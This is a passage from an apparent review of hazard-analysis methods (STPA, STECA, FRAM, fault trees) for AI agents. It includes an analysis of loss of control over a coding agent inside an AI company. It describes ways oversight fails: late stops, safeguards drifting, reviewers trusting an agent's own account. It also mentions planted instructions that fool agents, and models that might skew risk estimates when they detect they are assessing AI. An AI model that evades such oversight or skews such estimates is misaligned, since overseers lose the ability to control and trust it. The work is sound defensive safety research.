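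The mix of questions a language model receives can greatly change its failure rate. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the easier set, a weighted average gives 87%. If nine in ten resemble the harder set, it gives 59%. A shop that sells lamps and one that sells made-to-measure curtains could therefore use the same refund agent but need different failure probabilities in their fault trees.

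Whether a model fails can depend on how a request is worded as well as on its subject. Zhao cites a study in which format changes that didn't alter the meaning changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A tester who tries only one polite, well-spelled version of each request may miss failures that affect customers who write differently.

Zhao proposes replacing a general score with a narrow claim about stated users, one version of the service and one kind of failure. In his invented example, a company will accept a customer-support model that answers billing questions only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of severe failures is below 2.5% per conversation. The tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company rejects the model. The claim also has an expiry date and a list of changes that require new tests.

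Such a claim is much more useful to a fault-tree analyst than a benchmark score, but it remains a proposal, and Zhao says nobody has validated the complete approach. He also says agents need further work, partly because their earlier actions change the conditions for later ones. He adds that a low average failure rate doesn't establish safety against attackers.

### Working with rough rates or none

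Researchers have responded to the missing failure rates by accepting less precision, consulting experts, or choosing controls that don't depend on a rate.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which combines event trees, fault trees and failure rates and is used for nuclear plants, for AI systems. The original method combines the known failure rates of separate components, but a neural network doesn't have separate components with known failure rates. The researchers compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

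They therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. In the refund agent's tree, 5 cases in 100,000 fall in the band from 1 to 10, and 30 fall in the band from 10 to 100, so the bands still show the effect of the shared weakness. Rates of 5 and 8 fall in the same band, but the shop couldn't have measured that difference anyway. The bands are less helpful near a boundary, where 9 and 11 cases get different labels.

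Wisakanto and colleagues find hazards without a list of components, using a method they call aspect-oriented hazard analysis. The assessor goes through aspects of the AI system in four groups and traces how each aspect could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. For the refund agent, the assessor might find these hazards in the four groups.

| Group | Aspect of the refund agent | Possible hazard |
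|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | It writes convincing prose | A customer believes a false explanation and gives up a valid claim |
| Domain knowledge | It has learned other shops' usual policies from its training text | It applies a common 30-day limit in place of the shop's 60 days |
| Affordances (what its surroundings let it do) | It can issue refunds | It pays someone with no claim |
| Impact domains | Customers' privacy | Working backwards, the assessor reaches the order lookup |

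The hazard in the first row comes from the AI system's competence, so an analyst looking only for malfunctions could easily miss it. The scheme has no natural stopping point, however. Murray and colleagues say it offers a systematic but potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios, and analysts must still use judgement to set the likelihood bands.

Expert estimates, as in the December 2025 method, can fill more of the gaps, but their quality varies. The shop's employees have read thousands of customer messages, so they could probably estimate how often customers send misleading ones. They would have little basis for estimating how often the same trick fools both language models, so the shop should spend its testing budget on that figure.

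Gutfraind and Bier argue in *From nuclear safety to LLM security* that full probabilistic analysis is impractical for systems built on language models. The usual calculation multiplies the frequency of each event by its consequences and adds up the results. This requires a complete list of events, which nobody has for a new technology with adversaries who adapt. They recommend a catalogue of more than a hundred strategies from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields, in five groups: robust design, detection and response, systematic analysis, measures against adversaries, and planning in stages.

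Many of these are familiar, such as overlapping defences, or a system that hands over to a person when something looks abnormal. For a small internal tool, *From nuclear safety to LLM security* recommends mostly ordinary good design. Valuable or complex systems, and any that face attackers, need more. Limited evidence suggests that the catalogue produces new ideas. When its developers went through it to reduce hallucinations in an existing system, they judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and had already considered or used another 31%. However, they were assessing their own catalogue, and the figures don't show whether hallucinations fell.

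The 100-dollar limit in the refund tool is a control of this kind. The shop knows that it caps each loss, even without knowing whether the agent fails once in a thousand conversations or once in a million. But the shop needs a rough rate to decide whether to pay someone to review refunds at weekends. Gutfraind and Bier expect organisations to move towards using probabilities as data accumulate, because probabilities may lead to more cost-effective controls.

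### Objections from a 2026 workshop

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance to discuss numerical risk models for advanced AI. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so some of these objections come from people who developed the methods. The discussion focused on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but most of the objections also apply to smaller systems.

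Most current risk models assume their quantities are independent, and the workshop paper says this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Accounting for every relationship soon becomes laborious, because five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45. The December 2025 method partly addresses this by asking experts about AI models at a stated level of ability. It doesn't remove errors that the experts make in the same direction. If they estimate the probability of each of five steps as 0.4 when it should be 0.5, multiplying their estimates gives about a third of the correct result.

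Bayesian networks, which Jackson and colleagues discuss as an alternative, can represent such relationships. In these diagrams, the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. The refund agent's table is a very simple case, since the checker's miss rate depends on whether the agent was fooled. But Bayesian networks need much more data, because an event with ten yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations.

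Another weakness is that an analysis includes only some scenarios, so its total tends to be a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is acceptable for comparing two controls, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound. The shop's tree covers misleading instructions but leaves out honest misunderstandings, database errors and theft by employees, so "30 in 100,000" is not the rate of all wrong payments.

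Participants also doubted that more detail would help when there is so little evidence. A large tree with many precise inputs can give a false sense of accuracy. They had similar doubts about benchmarks, which show that a model has an ability but not how often people will use it to cause harm. Most risk models also describe attackers and defenders at one moment, although both change their behaviour, sometimes during a single attack.

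The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can check the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but the catastrophes in these models haven't happened. Researchers can check some of the parts, for instance by comparing an expert's estimate with an experiment in which novices attempt a task with and without AI. They can also vary the inputs to see how much each one affects the result, though this doesn't show whether the model is right. In the refund agent's tree, raising the checker's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.6 multiplies the result by six, so the shop knows it needs better evidence for that rate.

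Using language models as substitute experts drew both interest and concern. Human specialists who understand both AI and, say, biological weapons are rare and expensive, and Jackson and colleagues mention recent work in which simulated experts gave estimates close to those of people. But the simulated experts are built on the same kind of system whose risk they estimate, so a shared error could affect both the system and the estimate of its risk, just as one trick can fool both an agent and its checker. More capable models might also skew their answers if they detected that they were helping to assess AI.

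The participants still saw a use for numerical estimates, but they favoured several imperfect risk models over a single one, much as climate scientists compare different models. If two risk models disagree about the size of the annual loss but agree on which control reduces it most, a decision-maker can still choose that control. This works only if the models don't all rely on the same doubtful assumption, such as independence.

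They also wanted analysts to track the assumption behind each number, as an STPA team can do for its entries. For the refund agent, analysts would have to recheck the 0.05 and the 0.6 if the supplier provided a new model, and the 0.01 if a trick spread among customers.

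## Systems-based hazard analysis of a coding agent inside an AI company

Fault trees and numerical risk models treat harm as the result of events, but an AI company could also lose control of its own software gradually, with no single event for an analyst to diagram. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for such hazards in a company whose engineers use a coding agent to write the company's own software. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop AI's changes to the company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment processes in time to prevent serious harm.

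The company is a composite that the researchers assembled from laws, research on controlling AI agents, and AI developers' safety frameworks and risk reports. They don't claim that any real developer works exactly this way. The company already restricts access to sensitive resources, monitors its agents, confines some of them to restricted environments, requires a person to review agent-written code before it joins the shared codebase, and gives employees a way to report concerns. The researchers wanted to know what could still go wrong with these safeguards in place.

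They used three methods from systems safety, a branch of engineering concerned with dangers that arise from how people, software and organisations interact. The best known is STPA. They chose not to use FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees, event trees or bow-ties.

### The case against the older techniques

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most safety techniques are 50 to 70 years old and rest on the assumption that accidents start with failing components. Software doesn't wear out or stop at random. It usually does what its developers intended, and causes losses when that behaviour is unsafe where people use it.

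Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst pellets, and they warmed it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene couldn't react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two did react and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The protective devices all worked as designed, but the pressure rose until the reactor burst.

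Carlucci and colleagues give a more specific reason for rejecting each technique, and the reasons aren't equally good.

They object that FMEA examines parts one at a time and so misses dangers that come from how the parts interact. This is largely fair. In the comparison on a text-to-image system, only the STPA found instructions that one team gave another too late.

They object that fault trees, event trees and bow-ties trace harm to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event. This is less convincing for fault trees. The conditions in Barrett and Baum's tree, such as nothing deterring a superintelligence, aren't failed parts, and a tree's top event can be a state, such as nobody being able to stop the agent in time. Koessler and Schuett make the better objection that fault trees and event trees reduce risks to yes-or-no events in straight chains. A tree can't represent a safeguard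 that weakens slightly every month, or a loop in which an effect strengthens its own cause. The point about triggering events does apply to event trees, which have to start from one, and to bow-ties, because a gradual loss of control has no obvious moment to put in the centre.

They say HAZOP assumes a clear design intent and isn't suited to an adversary. The design intent of a language model's replies is unclear, but a company's controls do have a clear intent. The oversight team is supposed to stop an agent promptly when its output is dangerous, and guide words such as "no", "late" and "other than" are easy to apply to that. The results would look much like STPA's unsafe control actions. The point about adversaries is also a poor reason for choosing between the techniques because, as they acknowledge later in the paper, it applies equally to one of the methods they chose.

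Their reason for avoiding probabilities is the best supported. There is no accepted way to divide a loss of control into steps, there have been no catastrophic cases to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature.

They cite Koessler and Schuett's review to justify setting the older techniques aside, but the review only partly supports that decision. Koessler and Schuett rate bow-ties as "recommended" and STPA as "encouraged", a weaker rating. They also note that experts still dispute whether STPA is more useful than established techniques, since it may find different causes of accidents rather than more of them.

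There is little direct evidence to settle this. Leveson writes that very few comparisons of HAZOP and STPA are scientific, and that the STPA teams are often inexperienced. In the comparison she considers best, a HAZOP team had analysed a fertiliser plant's carbon dioxide removal system before the plant opened and recommended 436 actions. The team had missed a requirement for cutting off a gas supply, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire later analysed the same early design. Both teams had at least a decade of experience with their technique, and both found ordinary faults such as blocked valves.

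Leveson doesn't mention that the comparison is biased against HAZOP, because the researchers chose a plant that had already had an accident the HAZOP missed. A fairer test would include plants chosen without regard to their accident history. The present evidence gives good reasons to add systems methods to the older techniques, but not to drop the older ones.

### STECA: reading safety frameworks as a design document

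System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming set out in a 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies Leveson's ideas to a system that exists only as an outline. The analyst starts from a "concept of operations", which describes who controls what, which commands they may give and what information they get back. They then check whether every control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate.

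AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on particular models, and the law. They analysed it in two passes:

1. They recorded each control relationship as a row with a controller, a command, the thing under control and the feedback. They marked each element as stated, implied or absent, and worked out what would have to be true for the arrangement to make sense. They didn't count it as a gap if the sources merely failed to mention a practice that the whole industry takes for granted.
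2. They compared these requirements with research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts, and judged each one to be supported, violated or unknown. An "unknown" is something that the company would have to disclose before an outsider could check it.

The model had 15 controllers and 21 rows, and the first pass revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public sources have a lot on enforcement and monitoring, where most of the gaps concern capacity, such as whether there are enough reviewers for the volume of code. They have much less on who sets the policies. These rows, slightly simplified, show the difference.

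| Action in the public sources | Who does it | What feedback they get |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on what the agent may access | Not stated | Not stated |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write quarterly summaries | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pause, restrict or replace the model if confidence in it drops | Not stated | Not stated |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | Not stated | The incident itself |
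| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | Not stated |
| Decide how far to extend a model's capabilities and use | Executive safety officer | Not stated |
| Report worrying behaviour by a model | Any employee | Their own observation, with no stated reply |

The first four actions have no named owner. This is most surprising for the risk assessment and the quarterly summaries, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires both, and outsiders should be able to check that a company complies.

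Leveson describes good management as a control loop in which the controller has a responsibility, commands give the controller authority, and feedback helps hold the controller accountable. By this standard, the first four rows lack a responsible person, and the safety officer has authority but no visible source of feedback. An officer who approves a model before its audit is complete needs to learn what the audit later finds, but the public sources don't describe how that happens.

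The rules behind the safeguards lack owners too. The sources describe four mechanisms that enforce rules (access controls, a list of permitted commands, automatic tests of security-relevant code, and restricted environments) but don't specify who writes the rules for each one. Carlucci and colleagues argue that without an owner, nobody notices when many small exceptions add up, because code reviewers judge one change at a time. In the refund agent's bow-tie, an engineer raised the 100-dollar limit for a sale and forgot to lower it. An owner of the limit would have been responsible for noticing the mistake.

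The researchers also report that their sources identify someone who can expand a model's use but nobody who can reduce it. Their own table, however, lists decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment under the safety officer, so somebody can reject a plan. The gap is that nobody is identified who can pause a model already in use. This is still serious, because a pause is urgent and a company has no time during an incident to work out who may order it.

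Combining several companies' documents can hide a gap at one company, because the composite has an owner if any company names one. It can also create a mismatch that no single company has, by pairing a power from one framework with the absence of its counterpart in another. Carlucci and colleagues add that companies may have internal owners whom they don't disclose. Their findings are therefore questions to put to a company, and a company could answer many of them by giving the owner's name and job title.

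### STPA: following one hazard through the analysis

The STPA began with six losses: intellectual property, integrity of ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code. Carlucci and colleagues concentrated on intellectual property and human control. All six are losses to the company. They leave harm to society to a separate, higher-level analysis, arguing that mixing the two would blur the system's boundary. The list therefore omits injury and death, and the analysis could overlook a hazard that hurts outsiders but causes the company no loss.

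They derived eight hazards from the losses. One is that people integrate the agent's work without effective independent checks, and another is that the agent works faster than the oversight team can respond. They analyzed the fourth hazard, H-4, in the most detail.

| Stage of the STPA | Entry for H-4 |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The safeguards don't match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use |
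| Constraint | The safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times |
| If the hazard occurs anyway | The company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
| If losses follow | The company must stop the model, audit what it did, repair the harm and test the safeguards before restarting |
| Unsafe control action | The oversight team stops an agent too late, after it has already produced harmful output |
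| Loss scenario: procedural delay | The team sees the need to act, but the company's decision process takes too long |
| Loss scenario: delayed feedback | The warning exists but reaches the team late |

Suppose a warning takes 20 minutes to reach the oversight team, which then needs 25 minutes to get a manager's approval to stop the agent. This 45-minute process was fast enough for the model the company designed it for, which took three hours to get from the first warning sign to a harmful change. If a new model takes 30 minutes, the stop comes 15 minutes too late, even though the warning system and the manager are as quick as before.

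The warning system would pass an FMEA because it meets its specification. The STPA entries point to several remedies. The company could let whoever sees the warning stop the agent without approval, or hold the agent's changes until someone has looked at the warning. It could also set a maximum time for the whole process and check that limit against each new model.

### What the STPA left out

H-4 is about safeguards that don't match the model. The obvious way to cause it is to approve a more capable model before updating the safeguards, but the analysis doesn't include this command, and nobody in its control diagram approves models or sets safeguards. The diagram has only three controllers: the oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. Between them they have seven commands, such as stopping an agent, changing its permissions and writing code.

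The omission arose because the researchers merged everyone responsible for safety into one box to keep the STPA diagram readable. STECA had 15 controllers, including the safety officer. Adding the officer to the STPA, with "approve a new model" as a command, would produce a more direct unsafe control action, in which the officer approves the model before anyone has adjusted the safeguards. The first loss scenario might be that nobody has the job of adjusting them, which is the kind of gap that STECA found.

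The links between entries are also imprecise. STPA's advocates value traceability, which means being able to trace each unsafe control action back to a hazard and a loss. In the paper's full table, 18 of the 22 unsafe control actions link to H-4, so the link does little to distinguish them. The table links the oversight team's late stop to H-4, but not the same team's failure to stop an agent at all. It links none of the late commands from people to the hazard about an agent outpacing its oversight, though they seem to belong there. A company that used the table to decide which commands to fix for that hazard would miss the late stop.

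The explanations for the unsafe control actions came partly from language models. One model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a second instance grouped them into 35 general types. Some of the most useful types concern ordinary organisational behaviour:

- An employee knows the safe course of action but would pay a personal or professional price for taking it.
- Each controller assumes that another one is dealing with the problem.
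- After many false alarms, people stop reacting to real ones.
- After a safety failure, people overcorrect and make the opposite mistake, such as stopping an agent that is working normally.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can skew which scenarios people consider, and they call the types candidates rather than a complete list.

### FRAM: how routine work weakens safeguards

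The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book, is for accidents in which nobody gives an unsafe command and nothing fails. The analyst lists the activities in the work and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Two activities are connected when the output of one serves as, for example, the input or a control of the other. The analyst then considers how much each output normally varies, and what happens when several activities are near the lax limit of what is acceptable at the same time. Hollnagel calls the combined effect resonance.

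Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities. Developers give the agent tasks, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automatic tests determine whether it is accepted, and monitors look for worrying behaviour. The other two are background activities that supply the computers and set the policies. The researchers identified four patterns.

**Safeguards drift together.** The policy activity controls all the others. Over months, managers grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and leave the review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision is sensible, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, so they all weaken the safeguards. If three independent checks each miss 10% of bad changes, 1 bad change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check's miss rate doubles to 20%, 8 in 1,000 get through, which is eight times as many.

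**A new model arrives overnight.** The agent's behaviour changes at once, but the company set up its monitoring for the old model.

**The agent's work becomes the standard.** The agent writes code, reviewers accept it, and the agent reads it as background for later tasks. For example, the agent might write a payment function that wrongly rounds amounts down and a test that expects the lower amounts, so the test passes. An agent working on a later task then finds both and treats rounding down as the company's convention.

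The reviewer receives the agent's code together with its explanation of the code. Even a careful reviewer who reads the explanation first may confirm what the agent says it did without looking for anything else. A company could reduce this effect by showing reviewers the code first.

The patterns justify using FRAM to different degrees. The third is the best argument for it, because it is a loop and a fault tree can't contain one. The first is a common-cause failure, with management pressure as the shared cause. An analyst who had noticed it could put it in a fault tree, and the calculation for the three checks is that of an ordinary AND gate. The researchers noticed it because their FRAM diagram showed one activity feeding into all the others. The second is a sudden, unmanaged change, like the untested new catalyst at Moerdijk, and an STPA that included the approval of new models would have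 caught it.

The researchers also discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Reporting the discarded patterns is useful because it shows that the method can produce plausible scenarios that fail closer review.

The FRAM analysis is the least well supported of the three. FRAM is meant to describe work as people actually do it, which requires watching them, but Carlucci and colleagues worked only from published descriptions of how the work should be done. FRAM assumes that technology varies little, so they had to drop this assumption for the agent, whose output varies as much as a person's. It also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards.

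A company could test the patterns with records it probably already has. The researchers suggest tracking the time taken to act on an alert, the amount of agent-written code each reviewer handles, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. If the first pattern holds, exceptions will accumulate and reviewers' workload will rise. If neither happens over a year, the company has some evidence that its safeguards aren't drifting. The researchers also want regulators to require these figures, because a safety framework can show that a control exists but not whether it still works. They propose publishing summaries and giving the details only to an auditor, since the full figures could help an attacker.

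### How much depends on the analyst

Carlucci and colleagues write that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control diagrams and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to open judgements to inspection, not to eliminate them. They call their results "one defensible application of each method".

The study gives some idea of how much such choices matter. The same researchers divided the same company into 15 controllers for STECA, three controllers for STPA and six activities for FRAM. Merging the safety staff into one box removed the approval of new models from the STPA. Another team that kept the safety officer separate would probably have reported that approval as a main finding.

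The paper doesn't measure this variation, because only one team did the work. A simple test would be to give the concept of operations to two teams and compare the gaps they list. Gaps that both teams found would deserve more confidence, and the others would need a second look, though they could still be real. PHASE, the STPA guideline for AI developers, recommends that several analysts work separately for this reason.

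Carlucci and colleagues also report that STECA and STPA needed little adaptation for AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which shares an author with their paper, reports that its framework was also straightforward to apply to a chat-monitoring agent at an imaginary intelligence agency. Both assessments come from people promoting the methods.

The analysis doesn't rank its findings, because ranking would require incident records and other data that AI companies don't publish. A company using it therefore has about 50 gaps, 22 unsafe control actions, 35 types of loss scenario and four patterns, with no indication of where to start. The company would need to add severity scores, as in an FMEA. It could begin with gaps that are easy to close, such as not having named the person who may pause a model.

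### Objections to STPA

STPA is the most established of the three methods and has attracted the most objections. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* addresses several objections that AI companies might raise.

The paper answers the objection that the analysis takes too much time and money by noting that a company can start with one loss. It cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but the judgement was made after the incidents, when people already knew what had gone wrong. One of the two people who reported on the pilot also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

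One objection to using STPA is that AI companies lack the expertise. The reply is that STPA is systematic, so people can learn it. Training courses and consultants exist, and someone who already works in system safety could become familiar with it within a few weeks. Leveson's complaint about published comparisons weakens this reply. If inexperienced teams often do STPA badly, a few weeks of study may teach someone the four steps but not how to draw a good control diagram. An AI company is also less likely than an aircraft maker to employ safety engineers. An outsider experienced in STPA could draw the diagram with the staff who know the system.

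One objection to systems-based hazard analysis is that it is subjective. The reply is that data on the risks of the most advanced AI are sparse, and numerical methods break down for events without precedent, so expert judgement may be the best available tool. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants probabilities, but it doesn't address the worry that two analysts will reach different conclusions. The remedy for that is to use more than one analyst, whatever the technique.

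STPA can add to the hazard analysis that companies already do, because without a systematic method a company can't easily check whether its analysis is complete. In their frameworks, companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, which may overlook organisational causes. STPA also leaves a record that shows which parts of the analysis to revise when the system changes.

The argument about completeness is weaker than it looks. STPA makes an analyst consider four ways each command could be unsafe, but only for commands in the diagram, and an analyst can easily leave out an important one, as the missing approval of new models shows. The record of the analysis is more valuable, because readers can see from the diagram and tables Carlucci and colleagues published that the command is missing. This would be much harder to notice in the minutes of a workshop. The 2025 paper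 also concedes that other systematic techniques might find similar causes.

The paper recommends that AI companies run a narrow trial, which would test the claim that the analysis is redundant. One or two people would interview staff who know the system and compare the hazards they find with those the company's current methods had found. The company would record the cost, count the new hazards and judge how serious they were. If a second analyst worked separately, the trial would also show how much the results depend on who does the work.

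## STPA applied to a tool-using agent and to an AI hazard-analysis assistant

The STPA of a whole company by Carlucci and colleagues produced constraints that people would have to meet. In 2026, two other teams turned their STPA results into rules that ordinary software can enforce. One team analysed an agent that manages a calendar, and the other analysed its own AI assistant for writing STPAs.

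### A calendar agent, from losses to rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, using three tools that list events, change an event and send an email. The user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals what the appointment is for. This happens even though nobody has attacked the agent and every tool has worked correctly.

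This version of STPA starts from the people the agent affects. For each person, the analyst lists what that person values and inverts each value to get a loss. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause the loss, decides whether the loss matters enough to need a requirement, and rewrites any requirement as a specification that software can check.

| Stage | Privacy | Timely news |
|---|---|---|
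| Who values it | The user | The other people at the meeting |
| Loss | Private information leaks | They hear about a change too late |
| Requirement | Emails give only the essential details of an event, and no private reasons unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly tells everyone about every change |
| Specification | An event's details, and anything derived from them, are private from people who aren't attending it, and no email may contain details that are private from its recipient | One email to each person attending must directly follow every change |

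The notification specification restricts the order of tool calls. The privacy specification uses information-flow control, in which software labels data, passes the labels on to anything derived from it, and checks them before the data leaves the system. The software blocks the appointment's details because the colleagues aren't attending it, without having to classify the disease as a sensitive subject. The same rule would therefore protect the details of a job interview.

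Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers, which also suit the refund agent.

| Tier | Calendar agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist: the software always stops it | Private details going into an email | One customer's address going into a reply to another |
| Mustlist: it has to happen | An email to each person after a change | An order lookup before a refund |
| Allowlist: it goes ahead without a question | The first notification to each person | A refund of up to 100 dollars to the customer who placed the order |
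| Confirmation: a person decides | Private information in an email | A refund of more than 100 dollars |

The refund agent's blocklist entry covers the address leak, which had the highest severity in the shop's worksheet and which the refund tool's limits do not prevent. To enforce the entry, the shop would have to pass every reply through the same checkpoint as the tool calls.

Developers could forbid the calendar agent from sending any email after it has listed the user's events. A looser policy would hide unrelated events from the model or allow emails that follow an approved template. Doshi and colleagues want the software to ask for confirmation only when a decision could lead to a loss, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them.

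Rules that come from different losses can conflict. The agent has to list events to find a scheduling clash, and the strict policy would then stop it from sending the notification that the other specification requires. The privacy specification also causes trouble if the software applies it literally, because the meeting's new time inherits the privacy of the appointment it depends on, and the agent can't tell the colleagues when to come. The user's agreement to the new time could count as permission to share it, but somebody has to write that exception.

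### What the team built and what it proposed

Doshi and colleagues built a model of the agent in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Its analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data leaked into an email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none. Harmless sequences remained possible, such as creating an event, moving it and telling the participants.

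This result is stronger than a set of passed tests because it doesn't depend on what a language model writes. But it covers only sequences up to the chosen length, in a simplified agent whose labels are all correct. Software to intercept a real agent's tool calls, a practical way to write labels and a trial on real work are all still planned.

The STPA is also less complete than usual. The published example has no control diagram and doesn't go through the four ways each command could be unsafe. Checking these might have revealed that the agent can move a meeting five minutes before it starts, when an email is too late to help. The paper mentions that the agent could move a high-priority meeting or overwrite an important event, but neither requirement prevents this.

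The labels are the biggest practical obstacle. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A label could also be "unsure", which would lead to a confirmation request. Months later, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) found that the protocol still had no field for data sensitivity. *APPA* (2026) marks results from unlabelled tools "unknown" instead of assuming they are trustworthy or suspicious. A company could then label its most sensitive tools first, though it would still have to decide what an agent may do with unknown data.

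*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a small test of similar rules on a running agent. One policy gave the agent a clearance level, like an official's clearance for classified files. Another let it read everything but blocked its emails once both sensitive data and untrusted text had reached it. In five trials of each policy, no planted instruction got the data out, and the agent always completed the harmless task. Five trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, so confidence in the rules has to rest mostly on their logic.

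### STPA of a hazard-analysis assistant

In the other case, the assistant drafts an STPA from an engineer's description of a system. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that researchers use language models to analyse aircraft and medical pumps but don't analyse the tools themselves. The paper therefore applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. The controllers in its diagram are the language model, the automatic checks, the software that compares several models' answers, the gate that controls exports, and the engineer.

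Most of the hazards they found concern the tool's records and procedures. Each one led to a governance principle.

| Hazard | Governance principle | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A model call leaves no record | Log every call | The software adds a line to a log |
| Nobody can repeat an analysis because its settings are missing | Record the settings of each run | The software writes a file for each run |
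| Two results silently come from different model versions | Record the exact model | A field in that file |
| Logs keep confidential details of the analysed system | Keep only fingerprints of prompts and replies | The software stores a short code computed from each text |
| The assistant's written principles change between runs | Record which principles applied | A fingerprint of the principles |
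| The comparison reports total disagreement because models use different names | Match findings by meaning | The software compares the words in each finding |
| Someone emails a report with unresolved errors | Export only after the checks pass | The software blocks the email and the PDF |
| A tampered description steers the analysis | Treat the description as data, never as instructions | "Prompt-injection resistance" |

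The wrong-version hazard matters because an engineer comparing two analyses might attribute a difference to the new brake design when a new model caused it.

Ordinary code can reliably keep the records and block the exports. The principles on matching findings and on tampering are harder to enforce. The matching principle warns against comparing wording alone, but the assistant mostly does that, by counting shared words. It matched 22% of the unsafe control actions in different models' analyses, whereas a method that compares meanings matched 75%, so an engineer would see far more disagreement between the models than there is. Tampering is hard to prevent because no code can guarantee that a language model will ignore an instruction in its input.

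Tetteh and colleagues also wrote 21 tool principles about the content of the analysis, which go into the model's prompt.

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3 | Consider all four ways in which each command could be unsafe |
| Accuracy | 3 | Don't invent safety standards |
| Specificity | 3 | Give every constraint a condition that somebody can test |
| Humility | 3 | List what the analysis may have missed |
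| Consistency | 3 | State the settings that affect whether a run is repeatable |
| Confidentiality | 2 | Don't use details from earlier sessions |
| Collaboration | 4 | Ask the engineer to review each part |

They say that both sets of principles came from the STPA, but when they explain how, they match only the eight governance principles to particular hazards.

### Code creates the rows and the model fills them

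A language model asked for a complete worksheet may omit rows without any warning. In this assistant, the model proposes the losses, hazards and control diagram. Ordinary code then creates four rows for each command in the diagram, one for each way a command can be unsafe. The model must fill each row with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies, and the code then adds a safety constraint row for each unsafe control action. For the refund agent's three tools, the code would first create twelve rows, including one that covers late refunds.

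An STPA worksheet is complete only for the commands in the diagram, and here the model draws the diagram. Given the same description of the assistant, GPT-4o produced an analysis with 48 rows and Claude Sonnet 4 produced one with 248, and each was complete for the commands in its own diagram.

A model may also fill in a row just because it is empty. Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 rows of its analysis of the assistant and never marked one as not applicable. This is a reason for suspicion, although Tetteh and colleagues treat it as a sign of completeness. "Stopped too soon" hardly makes sense for a command that takes effect at once, and nearly all the message deviations for one of Guiochet's robots were meaningless. The opposite error occurred when DeepSeek-V3 returned eight truncated answers and the software recorded those rows as not applicable. The log shows what happened, but a separate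 label for missing answers would be safer, because a row marked "not applicable" gets no safety constraint.

After the model finishes, eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague words, missing confidence ratings, unknown standards and claims that the analysis is "certification-ready". If any check finds an error, the software won't produce a PDF or send an email unless the engineer writes down a reason for overriding it, but the engineer can always read the failed draft. These checks test the form of a statement more than its truth. They reject "the car shall brake in a timely manner" but would pass "the car shall brake within ten seconds", which is measurable but too slow to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

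### Tests of the assistant

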